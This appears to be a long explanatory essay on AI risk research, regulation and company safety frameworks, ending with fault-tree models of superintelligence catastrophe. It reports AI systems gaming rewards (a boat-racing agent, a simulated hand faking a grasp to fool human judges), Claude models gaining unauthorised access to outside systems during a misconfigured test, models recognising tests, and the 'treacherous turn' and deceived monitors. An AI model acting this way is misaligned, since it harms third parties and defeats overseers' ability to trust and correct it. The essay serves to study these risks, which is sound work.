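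There is less direct evidence about algorithms, and it is not very encouraging. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit for bias. Researchers who checked 391 employers found audits from only 18. Employers can decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other 373 broke it.

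The data company Palantir gave the New Orleans police free software for predicting crime, so the city council never had to approve a purchase and knew little about it. A news report revealed the arrangement in February 2018, and within weeks the mayor's office let the contract expire. Reisman and colleagues argue that an impact assessment would have exposed the software to scrutiny before the police used it. That is plausible if the police had completed the assessment honestly, but they had kept the software quiet for years.

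The clearest changes so far, in New Orleans and at the companies in *Gender Shades*, followed publicity from people outside those organisations. This supports the part of AI Now's proposal that would give outside researchers access to systems in use. Canada's government keeps the right to let outsiders test the software its departments use, but it decides who tests it and when.

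## Lists of accidents and misuse drawn up from 2016 to 2018

Buolamwini and Gebru could test facial analysis software because they knew what a failure would look like. Engineers could do much less with the warnings of 2014, since they couldn't experiment on a superintelligence that didn't exist. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers broke the general worry down into specific failures, some of which they could reproduce in simple simulations.

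### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In June 2016, six researchers, four of them at Google or OpenAI, published a list of possible accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". The researchers thought that arguing about superintelligent agents, as Bostrom had, could lead to needless speculation, and that people would learn more from existing methods.

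Many of the examples Amodei and colleagues gave involve reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns which actions earn more. DeepMind's Atari player learned this way. Dietterich and Horvitz had described some similar failures in 2015, but Amodei and colleagues also proposed experiments. They illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

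| Problem | What the robot might do | A possible experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster | Have a simulated agent move a block past vases, in a new layout each time, without telling it to avoid them |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess | Let an agent distort what it perceives, and see whether it still pursues the real goal |
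| Scalable oversight | Throw out a lost phone with the sweet wrappers, because nobody can check every item | Show the agent its reward in only 10 per cent of attempts |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens | Build many simulated worlds with different traps that a careful agent could foresee |
| Distributional shift | Use factory-floor chemicals in an office, or wash a pet with soap | Train a speech recogniser on clear recordings, and see whether it knows when it is failing on noisy ones |

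Side effects and reward hacking come from giving the machine the wrong objective. Oversight becomes a problem when people know the right objective but can't practically check often whether the machine is meeting it. The other two problems can occur even with the right objective, because the machine learns by risky trial and error or from unsuitable data.

The vase example shows how hard it is to write a sensible precaution. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering a box and loses a point for every second it takes. The route through the vase takes 4 seconds and the route around it takes 6, so the robot scores 6 points if it breaks the vase and 4 if it doesn't. The designer could subtract 5 points for a broken vase, but an office contains hundreds of other things to break. The designer could instead subtract 5 points for any object that is no longer as the robot found it. That would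 make the robot go around the vase, but it would also give the robot a reason to stop someone from putting down a cup of coffee, because that changes the room too.

Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This deals with the coffee, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box when it stops. Another idea is to penalise the robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. One standard measure of influence depends on how many outcomes an agent can reliably choose between. By that measure, a button that cuts electricity to a million homes gives an agent very little influence, because it offers only two outcomes.

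In December 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described a real case of reward hacking by a program that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players while crashing, catching fire and never finishing the race.

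In 2017 Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the list, tested a method of human oversight with Amodei and researchers at DeepMind. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. A second program learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the robot's reward. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. In another trial, a simulated hand learned to fool the people judging it by hovering between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. This weakness also matters for chatbots, including ChatGPT, because companies later trained them with a version of the method.

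One standard remedy for distributional shift is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new setting. If pets appear in 1 in 1,000 training pictures but 1 in 10 pictures from the office, each training picture of a pet counts 100 times as much. A handful of pictures then largely determines what the robot does around pets, and if the training data contained none, there is nothing to weight. The method also assumes that the right response to a picture is the same in training and in the office. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption untestable and warn that the system could fail without anyone noticing.

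In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the list identifies hazards but gives no likelihoods or losses. Amodei and colleagues reasonably expected the problems to matter more as machines became more autonomous and worked in more complicated places, but small experiments can't confirm this. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a set of simulated worlds called AI Safety Gridworlds, in which one task is to cross a space without changing it irreversibly. A program that passes has learned to avoid one kind of damage in a very simple world. To do the same in an office, it would have to understand the value of everything there, including things its reward doesn't cover.

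### Attackers and defenders in Arizona

In February 2017, Eric Horvitz organised a weekend workshop at Arizona State University with Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Lawrence Krauss, where participants acted out AI disaster scenarios. The participants contributed the scenarios themselves, according to CSER's *Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes*. A "red team" then played the attackers and a "blue team" the defenders, a format familiar from computer security.

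Musk and Tallinn paid for the event. According to New Equipment Digest's *AI Scientists Gather to Plot Doomsday Scenarios (and Solutions)*, some 40 scientists, security experts and policy specialists took part, and the scenarios ranged from stock-market manipulation to global warfare. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, devised the stock-market scenario, according to the university's *AI* (2017). Another scenario involved hacking self-driving cars.

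This exercise is good at finding weak defences. The blue team has to say exactly who would do what, and a precaution that sounds adequate in general may fail once somebody tries to get around it. The exercise is a poor way to estimate likelihood, because the red team's job is to be inventive. A detailed story also tends to seem more plausible than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable.

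An opponent also changes the engineering problem. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that the receiver can detect accidental errors. But someone who alters the message on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a method that uses a secret key. Similarly, a system that behaves well in 999 out of 1,000 random situations may be safe enough against accidents, but an attacker will look for the situation in which it fails.

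### The report on malicious use

A second workshop, held in Oxford the same month, led a year later to a list of deliberate harms, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). Its 26 authors, who included Clark and Amodei, came from universities, non-profits and companies. The paper covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and it left out unintended harms, such as mass unemployment or a race in which competitors cut corners on safety.

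Brundage and colleagues argued mainly that AI would reduce the labour needed for attacks. A fraudster can send one generic message to a million people, nearly all of whom will ignore it, or study a few victims and write to each personally. Few criminals have the time to do both. Software that does the research and writing removes this trade-off, so the group expected personalised attacks on people who had not previously been worth the effort. They also expected attacks that no person could carry out unaided, and attacks on the weaknesses of AI systems themselves. Because the same tools have legitimate uses, researchers can't avoid the problem by refusing to build anything harmful.

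They sorted the threats into three domains. The last column of the table gives one later case for each.

| Domain | Examples from 2018 | A later case |
|---|---|---|
| Digital security | Personalised fraud, automated hacking | Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a state-backed group had used its model Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations |
| Physical security | Attacks with drones, tampering with self-driving cars | Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones that can follow a target by themselves |
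| Political security | Faked videos, targeted propaganda, state surveillance | In January 2024 a faked voice of President Joe Biden urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary |

In early 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62 per cent of people surveyed at a security conference expected one within a year. Some of their scenarios came true within the five years they considered. In 2019 an insurer reported that criminals had imitated a chief executive's voice to get €220,000 from a British energy firm, and *The New York Times* reported that Chinese authorities were using face recognition to track Uyghurs. Largely automated hacking took longer. The physical scenarios are the hardest to match to real events, because several of them involved terrorists or individuals, while much of the known use of AI-guided drones is by armies.

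This is a respectable record, but Brundage and colleagues said that the scenarios were not definitive forecasts, and a broad enough scenario will almost always match some real event. A match also does not show that the harm was as large as people feared. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result of any election they studied in 2024.

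Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on. The field should adopt proven practices from areas such as computer security, especially the use of red teams, and more kinds of people should join the discussion. These recommendations are vague, and Brundage and colleagues more or less admit this by describing their work as exploratory. They also listed more specific ideas for study, such as assessing risks before publishing research and giving people access to a model through a central provider instead of releasing it.

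In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and published the whole model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This could mean either that the caution had worked or that there had been little to fear.

One threat became real while Brundage and colleagues were still writing their report. In late 2017, people began posting "deepfakes", videos with somebody else's face swapped in, many of them pornographic. Reddit and other websites cracked down on them after press coverage. Brundage and colleagues thought this had probably slowed the spread of the technique, at least among less skilled users. Testing the software would not have suggested this precaution, which depended on the websites that carried the videos.

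### Machines, users and organisations

Critics say that lists like these, especially the list of accidents, treat safety as a property of the machine. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes this objection to AI safety research in general. The paper draws on system safety, an engineering discipline with decades of experience with dangerous software, which studies operators, managers and laws along with the equipment. On this view, a model is safe or unsafe only as part of the system in which it is used. A reliable medical program can still be part of an unsafe hospital if the staff have no time to question its advice. China Airlines Flight 006 also nearly crashed although its autopilot had no fault.

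Dobbe also objects to calling harm "unintended" when people could foresee the malfunction. If a company sells a product to hospitals knowing that it makes certain errors, "accident" understates the company's responsibility for the harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches each of three problems from the 2016 list to a real case and looks for what the technical description leaves out.

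Amodei and colleagues had partly answered this objection in advance. They described accidents as one class of problem among several and strongly supported work on fairness, economics and policy. They also wrote that a good technical method would not replace extensive testing or careful thought by designers. The objection applies less to Brundage and colleagues, who addressed legislators and websites as well as engineers, although they left out competition between developers. Later lists were broader, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues included monitoring and effects on whole systems in 2022.

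The reply fairly defends the 2016 paper, which never claimed to cover everything. But four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show why a company needs both to test its model carefully and to attend to the people around it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an outside partner had built tests of hacking skill in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration connected the models to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

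An engineer using the 2016 list might call this distributional shift, because the models' surroundings differed from those they had been prepared for. A system safety specialist would ask who should have checked the connection. A fault tree would join the incorrect set-up and the models' lack of caution with an AND, since correcting either would have prevented the harm.

In this case, Anthropic had a reason to prefer the explanation that blames the organisation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, a statement the company later retracted. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Looking at the whole system can therefore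 favour the manufacturer by drawing attention away from a fault in the product.

### Company safety frameworks

In 2023, AI companies began writing safety frameworks, which state in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them and what precautions must be in place if a model has them. Anthropic published the first that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. Amodei, Clark and Chris Olah, who had all worked on the earlier lists, were among Anthropic's founders.

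A company might decide that any model able to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon needs stronger filters and better protection against theft. Its testers would check each new model for that ability, and the company would not release a model that had it until both precautions were ready. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter precautions of this kind to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

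Such a rule avoids the argument about timing. In 2015 Hassabis thought it was too early for regulation and others thought it was urgent, largely because they disagreed about how soon dangerous machines would arrive. People whose estimates differ by decades can accept the same framework, since its precautions take effect only when a test result triggers them. The framework then depends on the test and on the company's willingness to follow a rule that it wrote and can change.

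Anthropic has rewritten its own safety policy. Mowshowitz lists Calvin's complaints, including that the third version dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Stopping may achieve little if competitors carry on, but the old commitment mattered to outsiders largely because keeping it would have required a sacrifice.

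The frameworks dealt with misuse before they dealt with accidents. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write that Anthropic's policy had so far taken effect mainly because people might misuse its models. They wrote the report as practice for a time when the policy would also have to cover what the models might do on their own, a risk they rated as "very low, but not fully negligible".

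### Three state laws

California made the voluntary practice mandatory. Under its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers of the most capable models must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. The law covers catastrophic risks, defined as those that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

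New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must report critical incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

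California's legislators left each developer to decide in its own framework which capabilities are too dangerous and how much risk is acceptable. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own rules. This lets the rules keep up with the technology, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. Calvin objected that this framework is weaker than the main policy and has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei again cited flexibility.

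Amodei also told Calvin that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, at a time when regulating AI was politically unpopular. Mowshowitz credits the company for decisions like this, made to its own disadvantage, but he also discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress, which would have overridden a good deal of state law. He is not convinced that passing it would have been better than passing nothing.

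### What METR could establish

Anthropic's framework also commits it to publishing risk reports, and the August 2026 report shows how much the method has developed since the cleaning robot example. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims that people did not intend, makes a series of linked claims. According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), these include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if it has gone unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, notes that the overall rating rose from "very low" to "low".

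METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

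A low risk rating that depends on a model's weak capabilities has to be justified again for every new model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 5 per cent chance of being severely misaligned. If it is, it has a 1 per cent chance of being capable of a catastrophe, and if it is capable, the safeguards have a 50 per cent chance of failing. The risk is then 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 4,000. If the next model is much stronger and the 1 per cent becomes 50 per cent, the risk rises to 1 in 80, even though the training and safeguards are as good as before.

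The review was also limited in scope. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But the internal version included examples, left out of the public one, that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

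More access would not solve the hardest problem, which is that a model that behaves well only when watched would pass the tests, as Bostrom had warned in 2014. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may realise they are being tested more often than it believes. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the published tests. This would be another case of reward hacking, in which the reward is a good result on the safety test.

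Ordinary oversights are a problem too, so someone has to check that the precautions a framework requires are switched on. When Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work for unauthorised access, it missed one of the four incidents, which it found while assembling records to share with METR. According to the security blog, the August report also disclosed that one of the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months.

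Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is the modern form of Good's concern about machines that design better machines. An earlier METR review had found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

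Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. It also reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second group of experts would want to see it.

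## The first taxonomies and fault trees of AI catastrophe

Amodei, Brundage and their colleagues listed things that could go wrong, but a list doesn't show which failures must coincide for a catastrophe to happen. A few researchers had begun working on that problem in 2015 with grants from FLI. They borrowed two tools from risk analysts: taxonomies, which sort dangers into kinds so that nobody overlooks one, and fault trees, which show how separate failures combine.

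### Yampolskiy's grid

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, classified the ways an AI system can become dangerous. He considered the route shown in films, where the system becomes self-aware and rebels, probably the least likely. His taxonomy sorts the routes by whether the system becomes dangerous before or after deployment, and by whether the cause is deliberate human action, human error, the system's environment, or independent change in the system. This gives eight categories, shown here with one of Yampolskiy's examples for each.

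| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer, or even a janitor, sabotages the software | A hacker reverses one sign in a medical system's goal, so that it tries to cause cancer instead of curing it |
| By mistake | Designers give the system a goal that disregards human safety | The system hears "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach" |
| Environment | Astronomers pick up an alien signal that contains a complete AI | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly |
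| Independently | A system that is rewriting itself starts to pursue its own goals | The system passes every test for years, then takes over |

Most safety researchers were working on design mistakes, but Yampolskiy thought deliberately malicious AI mattered most. He considered it the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because its builder can include every other kind of flaw in it. He added that sceptics often dismiss feared side effects because finished systems may never show them, but that this objection does not apply to a system designed to do harm.

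Yampolskiy is right about malicious AI, but his argument concerns how bad it would be and how hard it would be to stop. It doesn't show that malice is more likely than error, and every developer makes mistakes while few people want a catastrophe. His grid doesn't show which is more likely either, because it gives a bit flipped by a cosmic ray as much space as sabotage, even though he calls such a bit flip highly unlikely.

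The borders between cells are also uncertain. Yampolskiy admits that most problems fit several cells, and that for a self-improving system the line between before and after deployment is very blurry. "Independently" is the most doubtful label. If a system rewrites its own goals because its designers did nothing to prevent it, an engineer would call that a design mistake, and a court might too. The label "malevolent" depends on who is judging. Yampolskiy imagines the Islamic State building an AI to enforce its law and Western countries building one to enforce liberal democracy, and each side would condemn the other's AI.

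### From eight cells to a database

In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland began the AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks collected from other people's taxonomies. By March 2026 it held 1,725 risks from 74 documents, according to *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted a common vocabulary because writers use the same word for different dangers. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model that leaks its training data or to a government that watches its citizens.

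They needed a way to sort these entries by cause, and started from Yampolskiy's grid because it was simple, comprehensive and among the most cited. Then they tried it on real entries and changed it wherever it failed:

1. They split Yampolskiy's "cause" into two questions: whether the danger came from inside or outside the system, and whether anybody intended it.
2. Three coders found "cause" too broad to apply, so they asked instead which actor was responsible, a human or an AI. They moved "environment" to this question, since the environment has no intentions.
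3. They reduced each question to two main answers and "other", because most clearly described risks fitted one of the two.
4. A reviewer objected that "actor" confuses agents with tools, since people kill with guns but a gun is not an actor. They changed the word to "entity".

They could classify 1,480 of the risks with the finished version, which they call the Causal Taxonomy.

| Question | Answers, as shares of the risks |
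|---|---|
| Which entity causes the harm? | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Is the harm intentional? | Yes 35%, no 35%, other 30% |
| When does the risk occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

Yampolskiy's two columns are almost unchanged, but his environment row is now part of "other". The most common combination, at 18 per cent, is deliberate human harm with a system already in use, such as generating fake news for political gain. Deliberate human harm before deployment, which includes sabotage of the kind Yampolskiy described, accounts for only 2 per cent.

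These percentages measure what people write about. If ten documents repeat the same worry, it counts ten times, however unlikely it is. Slattery and colleagues say the database does not capture how likely or severe the risks are or how they interact. They also say they have not tested whether outsiders would classify a new risk in the same way.

The database is more useful for finding what people leave out. Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks into 24 kinds of harm, and the average document covered eight of them. Only 7 per cent of documents mentioned dangers that arise when several AI systems interact. Yampolskiy had pointed out in 2015 that a group of AIs may be dangerous even if each member is safe.

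### How a fault tree works

A taxonomy sorts dangers into separate categories, and a fault tree shows how they can lead to one another. The analyst starts with the disaster, called the top event, and works backward through direct causes until she reaches events whose likelihood somebody can estimate, such as a pump that fails to start. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen to cause the one above, and an OR gate means any one is enough.

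The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 combined fault trees with event trees, which run in the opposite direction. Jackson and colleagues explain that an event tree starts from an initial mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branches at each point where a safety system or an operator can succeed or fail.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor core melts only if a pipe breaks and both emergency pumps fail. A pipe breaks in one year out of 1,000, and each pump fails one time in 100. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a meltdown risk of 1 in 10 million per year. But if both pumps draw power from one generator, which fails one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and the meltdown risk rises to about 1 in 900,000 per year. The tree also shows that money would be better spent on a second generator, which would remove most of the risk,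 than on better pumps, which would hardly help.

Analysts have since drawn fault trees for terrorism and nuclear war. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, had used them with a colleague to study how the United States and Russia might start a nuclear war inadvertently. Such a war has never happened, so superintelligence, which also had no precedent, was a less unusual subject for them than it would have been for a reactor engineer.

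### Six conditions for a catastrophe

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a tree whose top event is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, such as human extinction. They deliberately left open what else counts as a catastrophe, except that losing control to a superintelligence does not count in itself. They called this position contestable and adopted it because much of the discussion already assumed it.

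The tree covers a single route, Good's intelligence explosion. Barrett and Baum call the self-improving AI that starts it a "seed AI" and the rise to superintelligence a "takeoff". The route ends in catastrophe only if six conditions all hold.

| Condition | Why it might not hold |
|---|---|
| 1. A takeoff to superintelligence is possible | People may never manage to build even human-level AI |
| 2. Somebody builds a seed AI | Review boards might stop the riskiest projects |
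| 3. Containment fails | Restrictions on the AI might work |
| 4. People fail to make its goals safe | Researchers might prove the goals safe before launch, or train the AI as it grows |
| 5. The AI does not make its own goals safe | Sufficiently intelligent minds might become cooperative |
| 6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | Another agent might convince it that attacking is against its interests |

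The first three conditions together give the AI what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate the world completely. The other three make its actions unsafe. AND gates join all six, so reliably preventing any one of them would prevent this kind of catastrophe.

The lower levels of the tree contain many OR gates. A seed AI could be a new design or a copy of a human brain, and the copy would require scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation. An attempt to make the AI's goals safe could fail because the theory is wrong, a programmer makes an error or an adversary interferes, or nobody may try at all. Barrett and Baum repeatedly add a box for "other", much like the row Kaplan and Garrick reserved for whatever nobody has thought of.

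They put no probabilities in the tree because many of the quantities were highly uncertain, and estimating them rigorously would have taken far more research than one paper allowed. They still thought the diagram was useful for showing what could happen, which early events to watch for and where people could intervene. That seems right, and they were wise to leave out the probabilities, because they were unsure even about the tree's structure.

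In a more detailed version of condition 4, Barrett and Baum marked two gates "AND/OR?" because they could not tell which kind to use. One of them joins four safety measures that developers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to correction. The choice of gate can greatly change the estimated risk, even when the individual probabilities are accurate. Suppose each measure independently has a 50 per cent chance of failing. If any one measure is enough to keep the AI safe, the chance that the AI is unsafe is 6 per cent, because all four must fail. If the AI needs all four, the chance is 94 per cent, because a single failure is enough.

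### Bostrom and Goertzel in numbers

A year later, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) tried putting numbers on the tree anyway, in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. No survey had asked experts about these six conditions, so they took their estimates from a published dispute. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who wants to build general AI, had criticised Bostrom's book at length, and three of his disagreements with Bostrom matched conditions in the tree.

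Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether people would notice an AI's bad values in time. Bostrom expects a "treacherous turn", in which an AI pretends to share people's values until it is too strong to stop. Goertzel doubts that it could keep up the pretence, because its lies would quickly become complicated and people would still be smarter than it. He expects it to misbehave openly before it has learned what people object to and how to fake acceptable behaviour. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble".

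They also disagreed about how hard it is to give a machine good values. Bostrom points out that an AI that only wants to count grains of sand would be easier to build than one with anything like human values. Goertzel, drawing on an argument by Kaj Sotala, accepts that human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but notes that machines keep getting better at learning complicated things. Baum and colleagues add that nearly every human has acceptable values while almost none could conquer the world, so good values may be easier to achieve than that kind of power. This comparison is weak because people acquire their values through a human brain and upbringing, which a machine doesn't start with.

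The third disagreement is about whether an AI's values would improve on their own. Bostrom thinks an AI would protect its goals from change, because a future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on the same values, such as joy, growth and choice. He concedes that values this abstract could permit things people would find abhorrent.

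Baum and colleagues calculate the probability of catastrophe, P, by multiplying the probabilities of the six conditions:

P = P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄ × P₅ × P₆.

They set P₁, P₂ and P₆ to 1, because the dispute does not concern them. For each of the other conditions, they estimated the probability under Bostrom's position and under Goertzel's, then averaged the two, weighting each by how convincing they found the man's argument. For condition 3, they gave Bostrom a weight of 0.1 and Goertzel 0.9, so P₃ = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51.

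| Condition | If Bostrom is right | If Goertzel is right | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 4. People fail to make the goals safe | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 5. The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| Catastrophe (product) | 0.51 | 0.10 | | 0.25 |

Baum and colleagues inferred all of these figures from Bostrom's and Goertzel's writings. Neither man supplied any of them, though Goertzel commented on a draft. The researchers say they made the estimates with little effort, mainly for illustration, and that many could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

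They nevertheless suggest that Bostrom and Goertzel seem to agree that superintelligence is a major risk, since even a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is extremely high. The numbers don't support this, because half of the conditions were given a probability of 1. Baum and colleagues thought P₂, the chance that somebody builds a seed AI, was well below 1. If it were one in ten, their estimate would drop from 25 to 2.5 per cent and Goertzel's from 10 to 1. The 25 per cent is better understood as the chance of catastrophe if a takeoff is possible, somebody builds a seed AI and nothing deters the result.

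The choice of top event matters just as much. Someone who counts losing control to a superintelligence as a catastrophe in itself would need only the first three conditions and, with the same estimates, would arrive at 51 per cent.

### What moves the result

If Bostrom and Goertzel get equal weight on every condition, the result is 26 per cent, almost the same as with Baum and colleagues' own weights. The similarity is mostly luck, because Baum and colleagues sided with Goertzel on conditions 3 and 4 and with Bostrom on condition 5, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

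"Equal weight" can also mean two things. Averaging the two men's estimates condition by condition assumes that whether a man is right on one question is independent of whether he is right on the next. But if one of them is right about everything, and each is equally likely to be that one, the answer is the average of 51 and 10 per cent, about 31 per cent.

The model is more useful for identifying which disagreement matters. In the table below, one condition at a time changes from Goertzel's value to Bostrom's, while the others stay at their weighted estimates.

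| Condition changed | Catastrophe with Goertzel's value | Catastrophe with Bostrom's value |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Containment fails | 25% | 30% |
| 4. People fail to make the goals safe | 18% | 42% |
| 5. The AI does not make its own goals safe | 14% | 27% |

On these figures, a researcher who could settle only one of the disputes should study whether people can give machines good values. The treacherous turn, the most famous of Bostrom's ideas, hardly affects the result, because Baum and colleagues assumed that it changes the chance of containment failing by only ten percentage points. They reasoned that noticing bad values is just one part of containment. Someone who thinks people would never contain an AI that had passed all their tests would assume a much larger difference.

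Their decision to give the treacherous turn little weight also looks worse in hindsight. They argued that AI could already recognise faces but was nowhere near able to outwit people with a web of lies. In the same year, the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp its ball fooled people without understanding what it was doing. The researchers noticed, as Goertzel would have predicted. By 2026, however, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Recognising tests is a step towards the pretence that Bostrom expects.

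### When the conditions depend on each other

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if each one takes account of the conditions before it. For two events the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A has happened).

Suppose a takeoff is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, containment and attempts to make the goals safe each have a 90 per cent chance of failing. If it is slow, each has a 10 per cent chance. The average chance of failure is 50 per cent for each, and multiplying the averages gives a 25 per cent chance that both fail. The true chance is 41 per cent, because the failures tend to occur together. Both depend on the speed of the takeoff, just as both pumps depended on the same generator.

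Barrett and Baum knew of such links and mention that building a seed AI early might make the takeoff slower and easier to contain but leave less time to design safe goals. Baum and colleagues add that isolating an AI might make containment more likely to work but deprive the AI of chances to learn human values. In both examples, one condition becomes less likely as the other becomes more likely, so multiplying the averages could also overstate the risk. The 2017 formula doesn't show which effect is larger.

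The product also misses a case that Baum and colleagues describe. If superintelligent minds converge on universal values, an AI that began with good values might drift away from them. As they use the formula, a catastrophe can happen only if people failed to make the AI's goals safe at the start.

Long chains of conditions tend to make a risk look small. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that in a conjunctive model, where all the conditions must hold, the disaster can't be more likely than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, where any condition is enough, it can't be less likely than the most likely one. An expert might put the chance of containment failing at 60 per cent. Asked instead about a monitor, an off switch and a backup, the same expert might cautiously give each a 60 per cent chance of failing, which multiplies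 to about 22 per cent. The estimate has fallen by almost two-thirds, though the expert has learned nothing new. People also easily forget that if the monitor has failed because the AI deceived it, the other two safeguards are probably at risk as well.

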